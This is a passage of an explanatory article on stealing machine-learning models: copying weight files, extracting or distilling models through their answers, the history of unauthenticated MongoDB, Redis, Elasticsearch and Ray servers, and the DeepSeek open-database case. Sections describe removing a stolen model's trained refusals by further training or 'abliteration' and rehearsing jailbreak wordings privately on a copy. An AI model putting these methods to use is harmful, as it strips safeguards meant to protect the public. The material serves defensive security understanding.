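# How trained machine-learning models are stolen from the systems that store them

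## What a stolen model file contains and what a thief can do with it

Model theft is the copying of a trained machine-learning model without its owner's permission. A machine-learning model is a computer program that sorts, predicts or writes using numbers that a training procedure has adjusted on examples, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that a programmer wrote. Banks use such models to spot fraud, phone makers to recognise faces, antivirus companies to recognise malicious programs, and chatbot companies to produce text. Training one can take a great deal of data, computing power and skilled labour, but the result is a set of files that can be copied like any others. The thief gets a duplicate that works as well as the original, and the owner may not notice the theft because the original is still there.

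RAND (2024), an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts for a study of how to protect the most capable models. It counted at least one known case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time had leaked irreversibly. One was a language model from Meta, in 2023; the other came from the French company Mistral, in early 2024. Such a leak is irreversible because nobody can cancel a model, as they could a lost password, once it runs on somebody else's machine.

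### Weights, architecture and files

A spam filter small enough to write out in full has the same parts as a large model. Suppose the filter looks at two features of a message, the number of links per hundred words ($x_1$) and the number of sales phrases per hundred words ($x_2$), and computes a score:

$$s = 1.2\,x_1 + 1.6\,x_2 - 5$$

The filter blocks the message if the score is above zero. The numbers 1.2, 1.6 and −5 are the model's weights. A training procedure tried the formula on thousands of messages that people had labelled as spam or harmless, and adjusted the numbers until the formula made few mistakes. Textbooks often call the last number a bias and only the other two weights, but RAND counts all three as weights, which is convenient when discussing theft. The architecture is the procedure that uses these weights. It multiplies each feature by its weight, adds everything up and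 compares the sum with zero. Anyone who has the weights and the architecture can run the filter.

A large language model is the same kind of thing on a larger scale. It turns text into lists of numbers and passes them through dozens of layers, each of which multiplies its input by large tables of weights. A table with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns holds about 67 million weights. The architecture specifies the number of layers, their width and what happens between them, and can be written in a few hundred lines of code. RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights. An engineer could memorize it, many employees need to know it, and a thief might be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

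The files themselves show why that inference is plausible. A model file holds the weights, often together with the architecture, and three formats are common. A safetensors file starts with a list giving the name, dimensions and number type of every table of weights, followed by the weights themselves. The architecture is usually in a small separate configuration file, but a reader can work out most of it from the names and dimensions alone. An ONNX file contains both the weights and the sequence of calculations. GGUF, a format popular for running language models on ordinary computers, combines the weights with the settings that a standard program needs to load them. None of the three formats provides encryption, so anyone who can read the file can load the model. Many organisations also never design an architecture. They fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on their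 own data, and the starting model is often a published one whose architecture is already public.

### How large the file is and how long a copy takes

The size of a model file follows from one multiplication:

$$\text{size} = \text{number of parameters} \times \text{bytes per parameter}$$

"Parameter" here means a single weight. Language models commonly use 2 bytes for each parameter, so a model with 70 billion parameters fills 140 gigabytes (GB). A network connection that carries 1 gigabit (an eighth of a gigabyte) a second can transfer that model in about 19 minutes. A model with one trillion parameters fills 2 terabytes (TB) and takes about 4.4 hours over the same connection.

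| Model | Bytes per parameter | Size | Time at 1 gigabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million parameters (a small image classifier) | 4 | 20 MB | under a fifth of a second |
| 70 billion, compressed | 0.5 | 35 GB | under 5 minutes |
| 70 billion | 2 | 140 GB | 19 minutes |
| 1 trillion | 2 | 2 TB | 4.4 hours |

These times are best cases for the thief, since real connections lose some speed and the victim's own traffic competes for the line. Exfiltration, the movement of stolen data out of the victim's network, is far easier to notice when it lasts four hours than when it lasts a fifth of a second. RAND treats the terabytes of the largest models as an advantage for the defender, which is why its proposals include limits on outgoing traffic. The owner of a 20 MB classifier has no such advantage, because the file is small enough to send as an email attachment.

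### Where the copies lie

Training a model can leave many copies of it in storage. Suppose an insurer takes a published model with 70 billion parameters and trains it further on ten years of claims letters. The training machines read and write their files in shared storage. In many firms this is a storage bucket, a container for files at a cloud provider with its own rules on who may read and write. Every few hours the training program saves a checkpoint, a snapshot from which it can resume after a crash. Teams keep old checkpoints to compare them, or because nobody deletes them. A full checkpoint contains the parameters and the internal state of the training procedure. In a common set-up it takes about 14 bytes per parameter, or close to 1 TB for this model. A thief can leave the training state behind and take only the parameters, which come to 140 GB.

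The version that performs best goes into a registry, a service that stores versions of models for others to download. An engineer then bundles the model with the software it needs and uploads the bundle to a second registry, which stores packaged programs. The inference servers, the machines that load the model and answer requests with it, download the bundle from there, so the weights are now on their disks and in their memory. A nightly job copies the disks to a backup. With twelve checkpoints, an entry in each registry, four inference servers and one backup, the insurer has nineteen copies before it has sold anything. If it then compresses the model to 35 GB and installs it on the computers of brokers who want to work offline, there are more copies on disks that its customers control.

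A thief needs only the least protected copy of the weights. This is why RAND's list of urgent measures for leading developers includes keeping all copies on a limited number of monitored systems with access controls and reducing the number of people authorized to read the weights.

Access to a copy of a model usually requires a credential, which is a password, key or token that a system accepts as proof of permission. Programs need credentials, just as people do. The inference server needs one to fetch the package from the registry, and the training job needs one to write to the bucket. Both have to store their credentials somewhere, and a thief who finds them can use them too. Embrace The Red's *Machine Learning Attack Series*, a 2020 blog series by a security tester who built an image classifier called Husky AI to attack, describes such a theft. The route is hardly specific to machine learning: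 the attacker gets into an engineer's laptop, for instance by phishing, and uses its active login keys to reach the production machines, where the attacker can read and alter the model file. The same post suggests searching a company's internal code repositories for files with the extension that model files had at the time.

Sometimes a thief needs no credential. An exposed server is one that anyone on the internet can reach, whether or not it requires a login. A company website can run on one without harm, but if an exposed server holds a model and requires no login, anyone who finds it can copy the model. The same is true of a storage bucket whose rules let everyone read it. Often nobody chose to allow this access. If a product accepts connections from anywhere without a password by default, it stays open unless the person installing it changes that setting.

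### Copying the file and imitating the answers

In the research literature, "model stealing" mostly means query-based extraction, in which an attacker trains an imitation of a model on its answers without taking the model file. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) began this line of work, building on earlier results in learning theory to attack commercial prediction services.

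Their simplest attack works on the spam filter above. Many services return a confidence value along with the verdict, and for this type of model, a logistic regression, the confidence $p$ comes from the score by a fixed formula, which anyone can turn round:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}} \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The attacker submits a message with no links and no sales phrases and gets back a spam probability of 0.0067, which corresponds to a score of −5, the third weight. A message with one link per hundred words and no sales phrases returns 0.0219, a score of −3.8, so the weight on links is the difference, 1.2. A message with one sales phrase and no links returns 0.0323, a score of −3.4, so the weight on sales phrases is 1.6. The attacker has now recovered all three weights with three queries. In general, a model with $d$ features has $d+1$ unknown numbers, and $d+1$ random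 queries are very probably enough to recover them.

Tramèr and colleagues needed 650 queries and 70 seconds to extract a logistic regression model for recognising handwritten digits, hosted on Amazon's service. They also extracted a second logistic regression model on Amazon and, by a different method, two decision trees on a service called BigML, which took 1,150 and 4,013 queries. All four copies matched the originals on every input tested. The researchers had trained the target models themselves, in their own accounts, so the experiments showed a weakness in the services but were not actual thefts. Withholding the confidence values and returning only the predicted class meant that the attacks needed up to a hundred times as many queries, but they still matched the targets on more than 99% of possible inputs.

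Exact recovery of this kind is limited to small models. No one could calculate seventy billion weights, stacked in layers, by solving equations based on the text of a chatbot's answers. An attacker therefore collects a large model's answers in bulk and trains another model on them. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls the result a substitute model and its closeness to the original "fidelity". AI companies call the technique distillation when they use it legitimately to make cheaper versions of their own models, and a distillation attack when a competitor uses it on them. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, treats "distillation attack" and "model extraction attack" as synonyms.

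The scale of distillation has grown enormously since 2016. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax) collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI supported the general accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which named six companies and cited billions of tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. These figures come from the injured party and its government. Moonshot has denied developing its models by distillation, and IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reported that nobody had published server logs, account records or training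 data to support a later round of accusations. The volume may also have fallen, since early evidence in Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) suggests that new countermeasures cut it by around 90 to 99%.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who targeted the company's models by manipulating their exchanges with them, without breaking encryption or compromising a database. Defenders against this kind of extraction have to monitor what customers ask, whereas defenders against file theft have to monitor disks, credentials and network connections. Even the customer who looks most suspicious may have nothing to do with a file theft.

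A stolen file is an exact copy of the model, with all its abilities and flaws, including undiscovered ones. An imitation of a large model is only an approximation. It is good where the attacker asked the original enough questions and unreliable elsewhere, and its quality also depends on how good a model the attacker could train to begin with. Because an imitation has its own weights, studying its internals gives only indirect information about those of the original. A stolen file also retains the model's trained-in refusals, which the thief must remove if they get in the way. An imitation may never have had any, because, as OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* points out, a second model can learn the capabilities without inheriting the protections.

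### Running the model and removing its safeguards

The simplest use of a stolen model is to run it. RAND cites reported training costs of 78 million dollars for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly 200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models of 2023. It estimates that the computing power to run such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At half a cent, 78 million dollars would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. A thief avoids the training cost and pays only for the computing power. The model has to fit into the memory of the processors that run it, so the 140 GB model needs at least two of the 80 GB chips common in data centres, while the 35 GB version fits on one. The hardware needed for a trillion-parameter model is a real obstacle for an individual, but hardly for a company or a state.

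A stolen model file lacks some of the developer's safeguards, and a thief can remove the rest. The developer uses software to screen requests and answers, and staff to investigate suspicious accounts, but neither comes with the file. The developer also trains the model to refuse certain requests, and this behaviour is stored in the weights. Because refusal is learned, further training on examples in which the model complies can undo it. This takes a small fraction of the original training effort because the model already has its abilities and only has to stop refusing.

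Evidence that a model's refusals can be removed in practice comes mainly from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes "abliteration", which modifies a model so that it stops refusing requests, and reports more than 8,000 results for the search term "abliterated" on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. Peter Garraghan, founder of the security company Mindgard, told CBS that every open-weight model has such a version. The count certainly includes many variants of the same few models, and it does not measure how well each one still works. Someone with a stolen file is technically in the same position as someone with a downloaded one, because both can change any weight on their own hardware, where the developer cannot see them do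 it.

### Computing an input that fools the model

Many models, such as spam filters, fraud detectors, malware scanners and face recognition at a door, are built to stop someone. A person trying to get past one can use its weights to work out how. Tramèr and colleagues list evasion among the motives for extracting a model. They call access white-box when a user can download the model and black-box when the user can only send queries.

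Take a spam message of 1,000 words with 30 links and 15 sales phrases. Its features are $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1.5$, and its score is $1.2 \times 3 + 1.6 \times 1.5 - 5 = 1.0$, so the filter blocks it. The spammer wants to get below zero with as little editing as possible. The weights give him both the direction and the distance. The score falls fastest when he reduces the features in proportion to their weights, 1.2 to 1.6, and the distance to the dividing line is the score divided by the length of the weight vector:

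$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{1.2^2 + 1.6^2}} = \frac{1.0}{2} = 0.5$$

A step of 0.5 in that direction leads to the point (2.7, 1.1), where the score is exactly zero. He rounds slightly past it, cutting the message to 26 links and 10 sales phrases. The score is now $1.2 \times 2.6 + 1.6 \times 1.0 - 5 = -0.28$, and the message goes through. He worked this out without sending a trial message. A step of 0.5 in the wrong direction, to 34 links and 12 sales phrases, would have left the score at 1.0.

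The weights become valuable when a model has too many features for an attacker to guess how each one affects the score, unlike the two-feature example, where anyone could guess that fewer links help. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 features, three for each pixel. Without the file, an attacker can change these values one at a time and observe how the output changes. This takes over 150,000 queries for a single small step, though cleverer methods need fewer. With the file, the attacker runs the model once forwards and once backwards, as in training, and gets the slope of the score with respect to every pixel value at once. In a deep network the slopes change as the input changes, so the attacker takes a small step, recalculates and repeats.

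Because there are so many features, the change can also be too small to see. If each feature moves by $\varepsilon$ in its most effective direction, a linear model's score shifts by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and an average absolute weight of 0.001, changing all 150,528 features shifts the score by about 1.5, enough to change the sign of a score of 1.0.

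An attacker who has the weights can calculate which changes to an input would fool the model, but he can't always use them. He can alter an image's pixels freely, but a malicious program has to keep working after he changes it, which rules out many of the calculated changes. Researchers have nonetheless carried out such attacks with models copied from phones and security products. An imitation model can substitute for the real file, since inputs that fool one model sometimes fool another. Embrace The Red reports that access to the model made it very efficient to produce images that Husky AI got wrong, whereas images made to fool well-known public models had so far failed against it. Husky AI is only one hobby project, but it illustrates the advantage of having the exact file.

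### Rehearsing in private and probing for training data

A thief with a copy of a model can test attacks on it without the owner seeing the failures. He can run ten thousand variants of a malicious program past a copied scanner and release only one that it misses, or look for a wording that gets around a chatbot's refusals and then use it once on the real service. The owner sees only the successful attempt and has no earlier ones to learn from. Attackers who work against a live service, by contrast, need accounts, their failures appear in the logs, and the owner can cut them off. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic often banned accounts within two hours of the start of a distillation campaign.

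A model can also reveal some of the data it was trained on. Tramèr and colleagues point to kernel logistic regression, in which the model includes examples from the training set, so anyone who extracts the model also gets those examples. Neural networks don't store a list of examples, but they memorise some of their training data. With the weights, a thief can calculate the exact probability that a language model assigns to any sentence. If a 20-token sentence appeared in the training data often enough for the model to give each token a probability of 0.9, the whole sentence has a probability of about 12%. At 0.1 per token, the probability is one in a hundred billion billion. A high probability is weak evidence by itself, because stock phrases score well under any model, so a careful thief compares the result with that of a model that was not trained on the data. In the insurer's case, the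 thief could use the free, published model that the insurer started from. If a sentence about a named claimant's illness is far likelier under the stolen model than under the public one, it probably came from the claims letters.

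## MongoDB and other databases that shipped without a password

A thief doesn't need stolen credentials to get into a server that requires no login. Companies learned this from their databases, which store customer records, orders and logs, years before AI programs such as Ray and Ollama shipped without a login. The best documented case is MongoDB, a database from an American company now also called MongoDB. Meritech's *MongoDB IPO*, an investor's summary of the company's business, counts downloads from February 2009. For almost nine years after that, someone who installed the program and kept the default settings could end up with a database that anyone on the internet could read, copy or delete.

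### How a private database became a public one

Two settings control who can use a database over a network: which network interfaces it listens on, and whether it requires a login. A network interface is a point at which a computer connects to a network. Computers also have an internal interface called localhost, which carries traffic only between programs on the same machine. A database that listens only on localhost can serve a website running on that machine, but other computers can't connect to it. A database that listens on all interfaces accepts connections from any computer that can reach the machine.

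By default, early versions of MongoDB accepted connections on all network interfaces and had authentication turned off, according to *Security Practices and Management*, a chapter of the old manual. The manual recommended running the database in a "trusted environment", behind a firewall or on a private network, as the most effective way to reduce risk, and mentioned logins only as a further measure. Before version 2.0, customers who spread a large database over several machines could not use logins. John Meinel, an engineer at Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system, read the security page and reported back to his colleagues. "By default, there is no security," Meinel (2012) wrote in *MongoDB Security*, adding that anyone who could connect could do whatever they wanted.

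The assumption of a trusted network is reasonable in an office, where the company firewall lets only colleagues reach a database that listens on "all interfaces". But a machine rented from a cloud provider often has a public internet address, so the same setting exposes the database to the whole internet. *It's the Data, Stupid!* reported in July 2015 that Shodan had found nearly 30,000 MongoDB servers without a login, the vast majority of them at cloud hosts such as Amazon and Digital Ocean. Shodan is a search engine that tries internet addresses and records which programs answer, so finding an open database takes one search.

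In one of the first requests on MongoDB's public list of bugs and feature requests, a user called the setting "a little bit danger" and asked for localhost instead. Some of the volunteers who package software for the Linux operating system changed the setting themselves. In March 2011, McCallum (2011), in *make mongod bind to localhost by default*, added one line to the settings file so that MongoDB on Fedora, a version of Linux, accepted only local connections by default. Fedora's packagers later undid the change, and in 2015 a contributor to the Fedora Project's *MongoDB Security & Defaults* asked them to restore the line, pointing out that Debian and Ubuntu had kept theirs. The same version of MongoDB could therefore create a public database or a private one, depending on where the user had downloaded it.

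The company changed the default setting in stages. According to MongoDB's release notes, from version 2.6 its own packages for the main Linux distributions listened only on localhost, but the program in any other form still listened on all network interfaces. Shodan traced the complaint behind this change to February 2012, a little over two years before the fix. It also found that the company was still issuing an update to version 2.4 with the open setting in April 2015.

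By then the problem was public. On 10 February 2015 Saarland University announced that three students had found 39,890 open databases (*Cybersecurity students discover security gaps in 39,890 online databases*, 2015). SecurityWeek's *Thousands of MongoDB Databases Found Exposed on the Internet* added that one belonged to a French telecommunications provider. Michael Backes, the professor who led the students' research centre, told Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, a German science news service, that the problem was "not a complex bug, but its effect is disastrous".

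### The ransom wave

For almost two years after that announcement, the open databases mostly led to embarrassing discoveries by researchers, but then criminals began holding the data for ransom. Victor Gevers, a Dutch security tester who warned owners of open databases, noticed that someone calling himself Harak1r1 was emptying them and leaving a demand for 0.2 bitcoin. SiliconANGLE's *27,000 MongoDB database installations hijacked, held for ransom* (2017) dates the start to New Year's Day 2017, though other accounts put it in late December. It reports 200 victims at first, 2,000 by the Tuesday, 10,500 by the Friday and 27,000 by 9 January.

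The attack took no special skill. Niall Merrigan, a developer who tracked the victims with Gevers, told the journalist Brian Krebs's blog, KrebsOnSecurity (2017), that attackers searched Shodan for open databases, connected anonymously, listed the contents, perhaps copied them, then deleted them and left a ransom note. Other criminals soon copied the method and replaced one another's notes, so victims who paid often paid someone who had never had the data. By 10 January Merrigan had counted at least 29,000 erased databases. The security company Flashpoint confirmed at least 20,000, and Shodan listed more than 52,000 that were publicly accessible. The security company Sophos (2017) reported that the targets were old installations with default settings at cloud hosts, mostly Amazon.

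The criminals earned little, but their victims lost a lot of data. Sophos reported sixteen deposits to Harak1r1, totalling 3.2 bitcoin. According to DC Data's *MongoDB ransom attacks continue to plague administrators*, ten organisations were known to have paid, none of them got their data back, and only one had a backup. Kroll, which investigates such incidents, estimated that more than 200 terabytes of data were lost from MongoDB and a second database, Elasticsearch.

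Copying the data was optional for the intruders, but it is the important step for model theft. In December 2015, Shodan measured 684.8 terabytes on at least 35,000 open servers, an average of about 20 GB each. Copying 20 GB takes under three minutes at 1 gigabit a second. An intruder who copied everything and left no note would have changed nothing the owner could see. The counts from early 2017 therefore cover only intruders who announced themselves, and nobody knows how many came before them.

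### The version that changed the default

MongoDB's engineers scheduled the general fix for April and May 2017, a few months after the attacks. MongoDB announced that from test version 3.5.7, the server would accept only local connections unless someone explicitly configured it otherwise, however it had been installed. In September, before the change reached ordinary users, a second wave of ransom attacks hit 26,000 servers, according to ITPro's *26,000 unsecured MongoDB servers hit by ransomware* (2017). One group attacked 22,000 of them and asked for 0.15 bitcoin, then about 650 dollars, according to Trend Micro's *Hacking Groups Attack More than 20 Thousand MongoDB Databases*. Version 3.6, released by December 2017, made local-only connections the default for everyone.

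MongoDB 3.6 turned networking off by default but still left authentication off. Eliot Horowitz, a founder of the company, defended this in The Next Web's *MongoDB 3.6 comes hardened against database ransomware by default* (2017). He argued that users who turned on networking but not authentication had done so consciously, and "we can't help you at that point." This is a fair account of what the new version did. The users most likely to turn networking back on had a practical reason, such as a website that ran on a different machine from its database.

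Morag (2026), in *MongoDB Ransom Isn't Back*, used Shodan to find more than 200,000 MongoDB servers visible on the internet. About 3,100 of them let anyone in, and criminals had already wiped 1,416 of those. Morag works for Flare, which sells monitoring for such exposures, but his counts are detailed and hardly alarmist. The number of open servers has fallen by about 91% from the 35,000 that Shodan found in December 2015. The new default probably explains much of the fall. Some of it must have other causes, since eight years is long enough for old machines to go out of service and for users to move to hosted databases that a provider configures.

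Morag also found that container images can bring the old setting back. Many developers install software as a container image, a ready-made package that someone else has uploaded to a registry. Inside a container, localhost means only the container itself, so programs outside it cannot reach a database that listens there. People who build images therefore often switch MongoDB back to listening on all interfaces. This is harmless until someone connects the container to the machine's public address, which puts the database on the internet without a login. Over three months, Morag counted 763 uploaded images with this setting. Most had a few hundred downloads, but two had more than 15,000 each.

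### Redis, Elasticsearch and Amazon S3

Redis, a database that keeps its contents in memory for speed, came out in 2009 and, like MongoDB, accepted commands by default from anyone who could reach it over the network. An open Redis server was more dangerous than an open MongoDB server because Redis can save its contents as a file. In November 2015 Redis's author, Salvatore Sanfilippo, showed that a stranger could use this to plant a login key and take over the whole machine, and attackers did so on thousands of servers in the following months. Redis 3.2, released in May 2016, added a protected mode, in which a server with default settings and no password refuses connections from other machines.

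Elasticsearch, which companies use to search their own documents and logs, appeared in 2010. Its maker began selling a login feature as an extra in 2015. From October that year, new installations listened only on localhost by default, but those that customers opened to other machines were still vulnerable. The ransom attackers moved on from MongoDB to Elasticsearch in January 2017, and Infosec Institute reported that Merrigan soon counted more than 600 Elasticsearch victims. The maker still charged for its login feature at the time. It made the feature free in May 2019 and turned it on by default in version 8.0, in February 2022.

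Amazon's storage service, S3, by contrast, has made its buckets private by default since it began in 2006. Customers opened them, sometimes to publish files and sometimes because they misunderstood the access rules. In 2017 a contractor for the Republican Party left data on nearly 200 million American voters in a bucket that anyone could read, and in 2019 criminals used buckets that anyone could change to plant code that steals card numbers. In November 2018 Amazon added a single setting that blocks public access, and it has turned this setting on for all new buckets since April 2023.

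| Product | Release | First mass abuse | Change of default | Years from release to change | Years from abuse to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MongoDB | February 2009 | around New Year 2017 | December 2017: local connections only | nearly 9 | about 1 |
| Redis | 2009 | from November 2015 | May 2016: no remote connections without a password, unless the user changes the settings | 7 | about ½ |
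| Elasticsearch | February 2010 | January 2017 | February 2022: login required | 12 | 5 |
| Amazon S3 | March 2006 | 2019 | April 2023: public access blocked for new buckets | 17 | 4 |

The last column suggests that makers act quickly when they have little to lose from the change. The makers of MongoDB and Redis changed only the network setting, and a user who needed remote access could restore it with one line. Elasticsearch's maker had to give away a feature it had been selling, and Amazon had to risk breaking the set-ups of customers who published files on purpose. Four products are too few to prove this, and the dates of first abuse are approximate. Still, all four changes listed here came after criminals had exploited the old settings on a large scale.

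### Why defaults start open

Developers choosing a database usually try two or three in an afternoon. If a database ships open, with no password, they can install it, start it and store their first record within minutes. If it ships closed, they first have to create an administrator, restart the database with authentication turned on, and add the password to their program. If the program runs on another machine, they also have to work out why the connection fails. They may give up at any of these steps and try a competitor's product.

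A new user's first minutes with the database were important to MongoDB's business plan. In the prospectus for its 2017 share sale, the company said it gave away a version of the database to encourage "developer usage, familiarity and adoption", and relied partly on these users to persuade their employers to buy the full product. Meritech cites more than 30 million downloads of the free version, while MongoDB had just over 3,200 paying customers in January 2017, according to the prospectus. Davi Ottenheimer, who led product security at the company, announced the closed setting in *New MongoDB 3.6 Security Features*, where he also acknowledged that flexibility had led to widespread adoption among users who liked how easy the product was to install.

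The person installing the database then leaves the settings as they are. The database works, and nothing on his screen shows that strangers can use it too. If he uses the trial version in the finished website, he keeps the trial settings. Upgrading may not help. Among the open servers in Shodan's *It's Still the Data, Stupid!*, from December 2015, the most common version was 3.0.7, a recent release whose official packages accepted only local connections by default. Shodan took this to mean that many people were changing the default to something less secure, though it thought some might have upgraded and kept their old, open settings files.

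Much of the harm falls on people who chose neither the product nor its settings. The Saarland students found names, addresses and e-mails belonging to millions of customers. MacKeeper, a program for Apple computers, exposed 13 million user accounts through an open MongoDB database. NewsBlur, a news reader, exposed its database while moving it, and an intruder held about 250 GB of data for ransom. *Yes, the network is hostile, even yours* lists private reading lists and social media access tokens among the contents. Economists call this an externality, because the maker gains a user and the installer saves an hour, while the customers whose records are in the database bear a risk without being asked.

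A young company needs users above all, but as it grows it also has paying customers to lose. MongoDB warned investors in its prospectus that after a breach its software "may be perceived as not being secure" and that customers might leave. Anyone could download the free version anonymously, and the company acknowledged in the same document that it did not know who all its users were. It therefore could not contact them all, which left the software's default settings as one of its few ways to protect them.

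### Whether warnings were enough

MongoDB's defenders said its documentation already explained how to secure the database. Zeidenstein (2017) wrote on IBM's security blog during the first ransom wave that the company had "made no attempt to hide these issues" and had encouraged users to read its security instructions. Ottenheimer described the victims of the second wave as "misconfigured and unmaintained" installations and listed the free guides and courses that would have prevented the attacks. A post on the official Elasticsearch forum described such losses as "easily preventable with proper configuration". These claims are true in the sense that a careful reader of the manual would have been safe.

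It is less clear whether the warnings were easy to find. *SoK* (2016), a study of how the design of network software leads users into mistakes, examined the documentation of several databases. It concluded that MongoDB's security instructions seemed to have been hidden at first, and that a major revision followed the discovery of the 40,000 open databases in February 2015. Better instructions may not have been enough, because Shodan's count of open servers rose from nearly 30,000 in July 2015 to at least 35,000 in December and more than 52,000 in January 2017. But the number of installations was also growing fast, which weakens this evidence. A third of all downloads since 2009 came in the twelve months before Meritech's summary, so the share of servers left open may have shrunk even as their number rose.

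Redis offers a cleaner comparison. *SoK* found its security instructions clear and simple. Yet Softpedia (2015) reported in December 2015 that Redis servers were in the same situation as MongoDB's, and attackers easily found thousands of them in the following months. Even clear instructions don't help people who don't look for them because they don't know they have a problem.

Secure default settings can't protect a database that its owner has opened to outside connections and then guarded badly. Shodan considered the defaults of older databases such as MySQL and PostgreSQL fairly secure, since they listen locally and require some form of permission. *SoK* and Shodan examined the settings that makers shipped, while *NoSQL security* (2022) tested databases that were online. In those tests, PostgreSQL had the second-worst record of compromised databases, behind MongoDB, where intruders had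 got into 83.3% of the databases.

### Factory passwords and the law

Home devices had a similar weakness. Cameras, video recorders and routers asked for a login, but many shipped with the same user name and password on every unit, and owners rarely changed them. In 2016 a malicious program called Mirai spread by trying about sixty such combinations on every device it could reach. It assembled hundreds of thousands of devices into a botnet, a group of hijacked machines under one attacker's control. On 21 October 2016 attackers used Mirai to send a flood of traffic to Dyn, a company that translated web addresses for many large sites, and Twitter, Netflix and others became unreachable for many users. The owners of the cameras barely noticed. As with the databases, other people were harmed by default settings that buyers had left unchanged, but this time the damage was large enough to interest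 legislators.

The United Kingdom banned universal default passwords in its Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022, whose rules took effect on 29 April 2024. Each consumer device that connects to a network must have its own password or make the buyer choose one, and the maker may not derive the individual passwords from an obvious pattern. Fines can reach 10 million pounds or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The Act would have applied to the cameras that Mirai infected, but not to MongoDB, which is server software and had no default password.

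The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, in force since December 2024, is much broader, covering most software as well as hardware sold in the EU. It requires makers to deliver their products with a secure default configuration, except where a business customer has agreed otherwise for a custom-made product. Makers must report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting from 11 September 2026, and most other duties, including the one on defaults, apply from 11 December 2027. Free software that nobody supplies commercially is exempt, but the exemption probably doesn't cover a database that a company gives away to win paying customers. It is less clear what "secure" will mean in practice, for instance whether a database that accepts only local connections but has no login would pass. The rule applies mainly to products sold after the deadline, so it will leave older installations as open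 as they are now, just as MongoDB 3.6 did.

### The open database at DeepSeek

In January 2025 researchers at Wiz, a cloud-security company, examined what DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, had exposed to the internet. "Within minutes", according to Fortune (2025), they found a ClickHouse database that required no password. ClickHouse is a program for analysing large numbers of records, such as a service's logs. Its default settings resemble MongoDB's since 2017 in that it accepts only local connections but the default user has an empty password. If DeepSeek started from these settings, someone opened the database to the network and never added a password.

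The database held more than a million lines of logs. Wiz reports that it included chat histories, secret keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems, and CyberInsider dates the earliest entries to 6 January. A visitor could also take full control of the database, and so alter or delete records as well as read them. Wiz informed DeepSeek, which promptly closed off access.

Wiz did not list model weights among its findings, and a log database is an unlikely place for them. A thief would also have gained little from DeepSeek's best-known weights, those of its R1 model, because the company had made them public on 20 January, nine days before Wiz announced its discovery. But the users' conversations and the keys were private. Gal Nagli of Wiz included "API secrets" in his list for Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. These are credentials that give one program access to another,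 and CyberInsider noted that they might have opened DeepSeek's internal services. If a company keeps its weights secret, a thief who finds a key of this kind in an open log could use it to reach the storage that holds them, even if the log database contains no models.

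## Ray and Ollama: AI servers that shipped without a login

Ray and Ollama run on the machines that hold the models, unlike DeepSeek's open database, which held logs. Ray divides the work of training or running a model among many computers, while Ollama runs trained language models, often on a single computer. Both were released without a login. A stranger can run any program on an open Ray server and can use, copy or delete the models on an open Ollama server.

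### What Ray does and why its job interface had no login

The largest language models don't fit into the memory of one machine, and even smaller ones train faster on several. Ray splits up programs written in Python, the usual language of machine learning. It sends the pieces to different machines and collects the results. Its users call the group of machines a cluster and each machine a node. The American company Anyscale develops Ray, gives it away and sells a hosted version. In the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Welcomes Ray*, Anyscale co-founder Robert Nishihara described the goal as making distributed computing "as straightforward as writing Python code". Anyscale names Uber, Amazon and OpenAI among Ray's users, according to *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised*, a 2024 report by Oligo Security, which sells software for detecting attacks.

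Engineers give work to a Ray cluster by sending a program over the network to its job interface, and the cluster runs the program. The interface shares an address with the dashboard, a web page that shows what the cluster is doing. Until November 2025, Ray had no built-in way to check who was sending the program.

Suppose the insurer from the first section trains its model on a Ray cluster. The training program has to read the claims letters, load the published model and write checkpoints to the storage bucket, so the cluster has the credentials to do so. A stranger who can reach the job interface can submit his own program, and Ray will run it on the same machines with the same credentials. He can then read the letters and the checkpoints without finding a bug in Ray's code.

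Ray's developers openly warn on the manual's *Security* page that the software doesn't differentiate between "a tuning experiment, a rootkit install, or an S3 bucket inspection". (A rootkit is malicious software that hides deep inside a machine.) They tell users to run clusters on a controlled network and to give projects separate clusters if one shouldn't have access to another's work.

### The dispute over CVE-2023-48022

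In late 2023, researcher Sierra Haex and the security companies Bishop Fox and Protect AI reported five vulnerabilities in Ray. Each received a CVE number, an identifier in a public catalogue of software flaws. Anyscale fixed four and disputed the fifth, CVE-2023-48022, which was the missing login.

Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) explains why Ray had no login. Ray exists to run code that people send to it, so anyone allowed to contact the dashboard is also allowed to run code. The security boundary therefore lies outside the cluster, and users must keep untrusted machines, such as those on the public internet, from reaching it. Anyscale had considered a login but feared that users would rely on it too much and get only "the facade of security". It still promised to add one in a future release, as an extra layer, because "reasonable minds can differ". Oligo Security adds that a login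 was complicated to build and might have broken existing programs.

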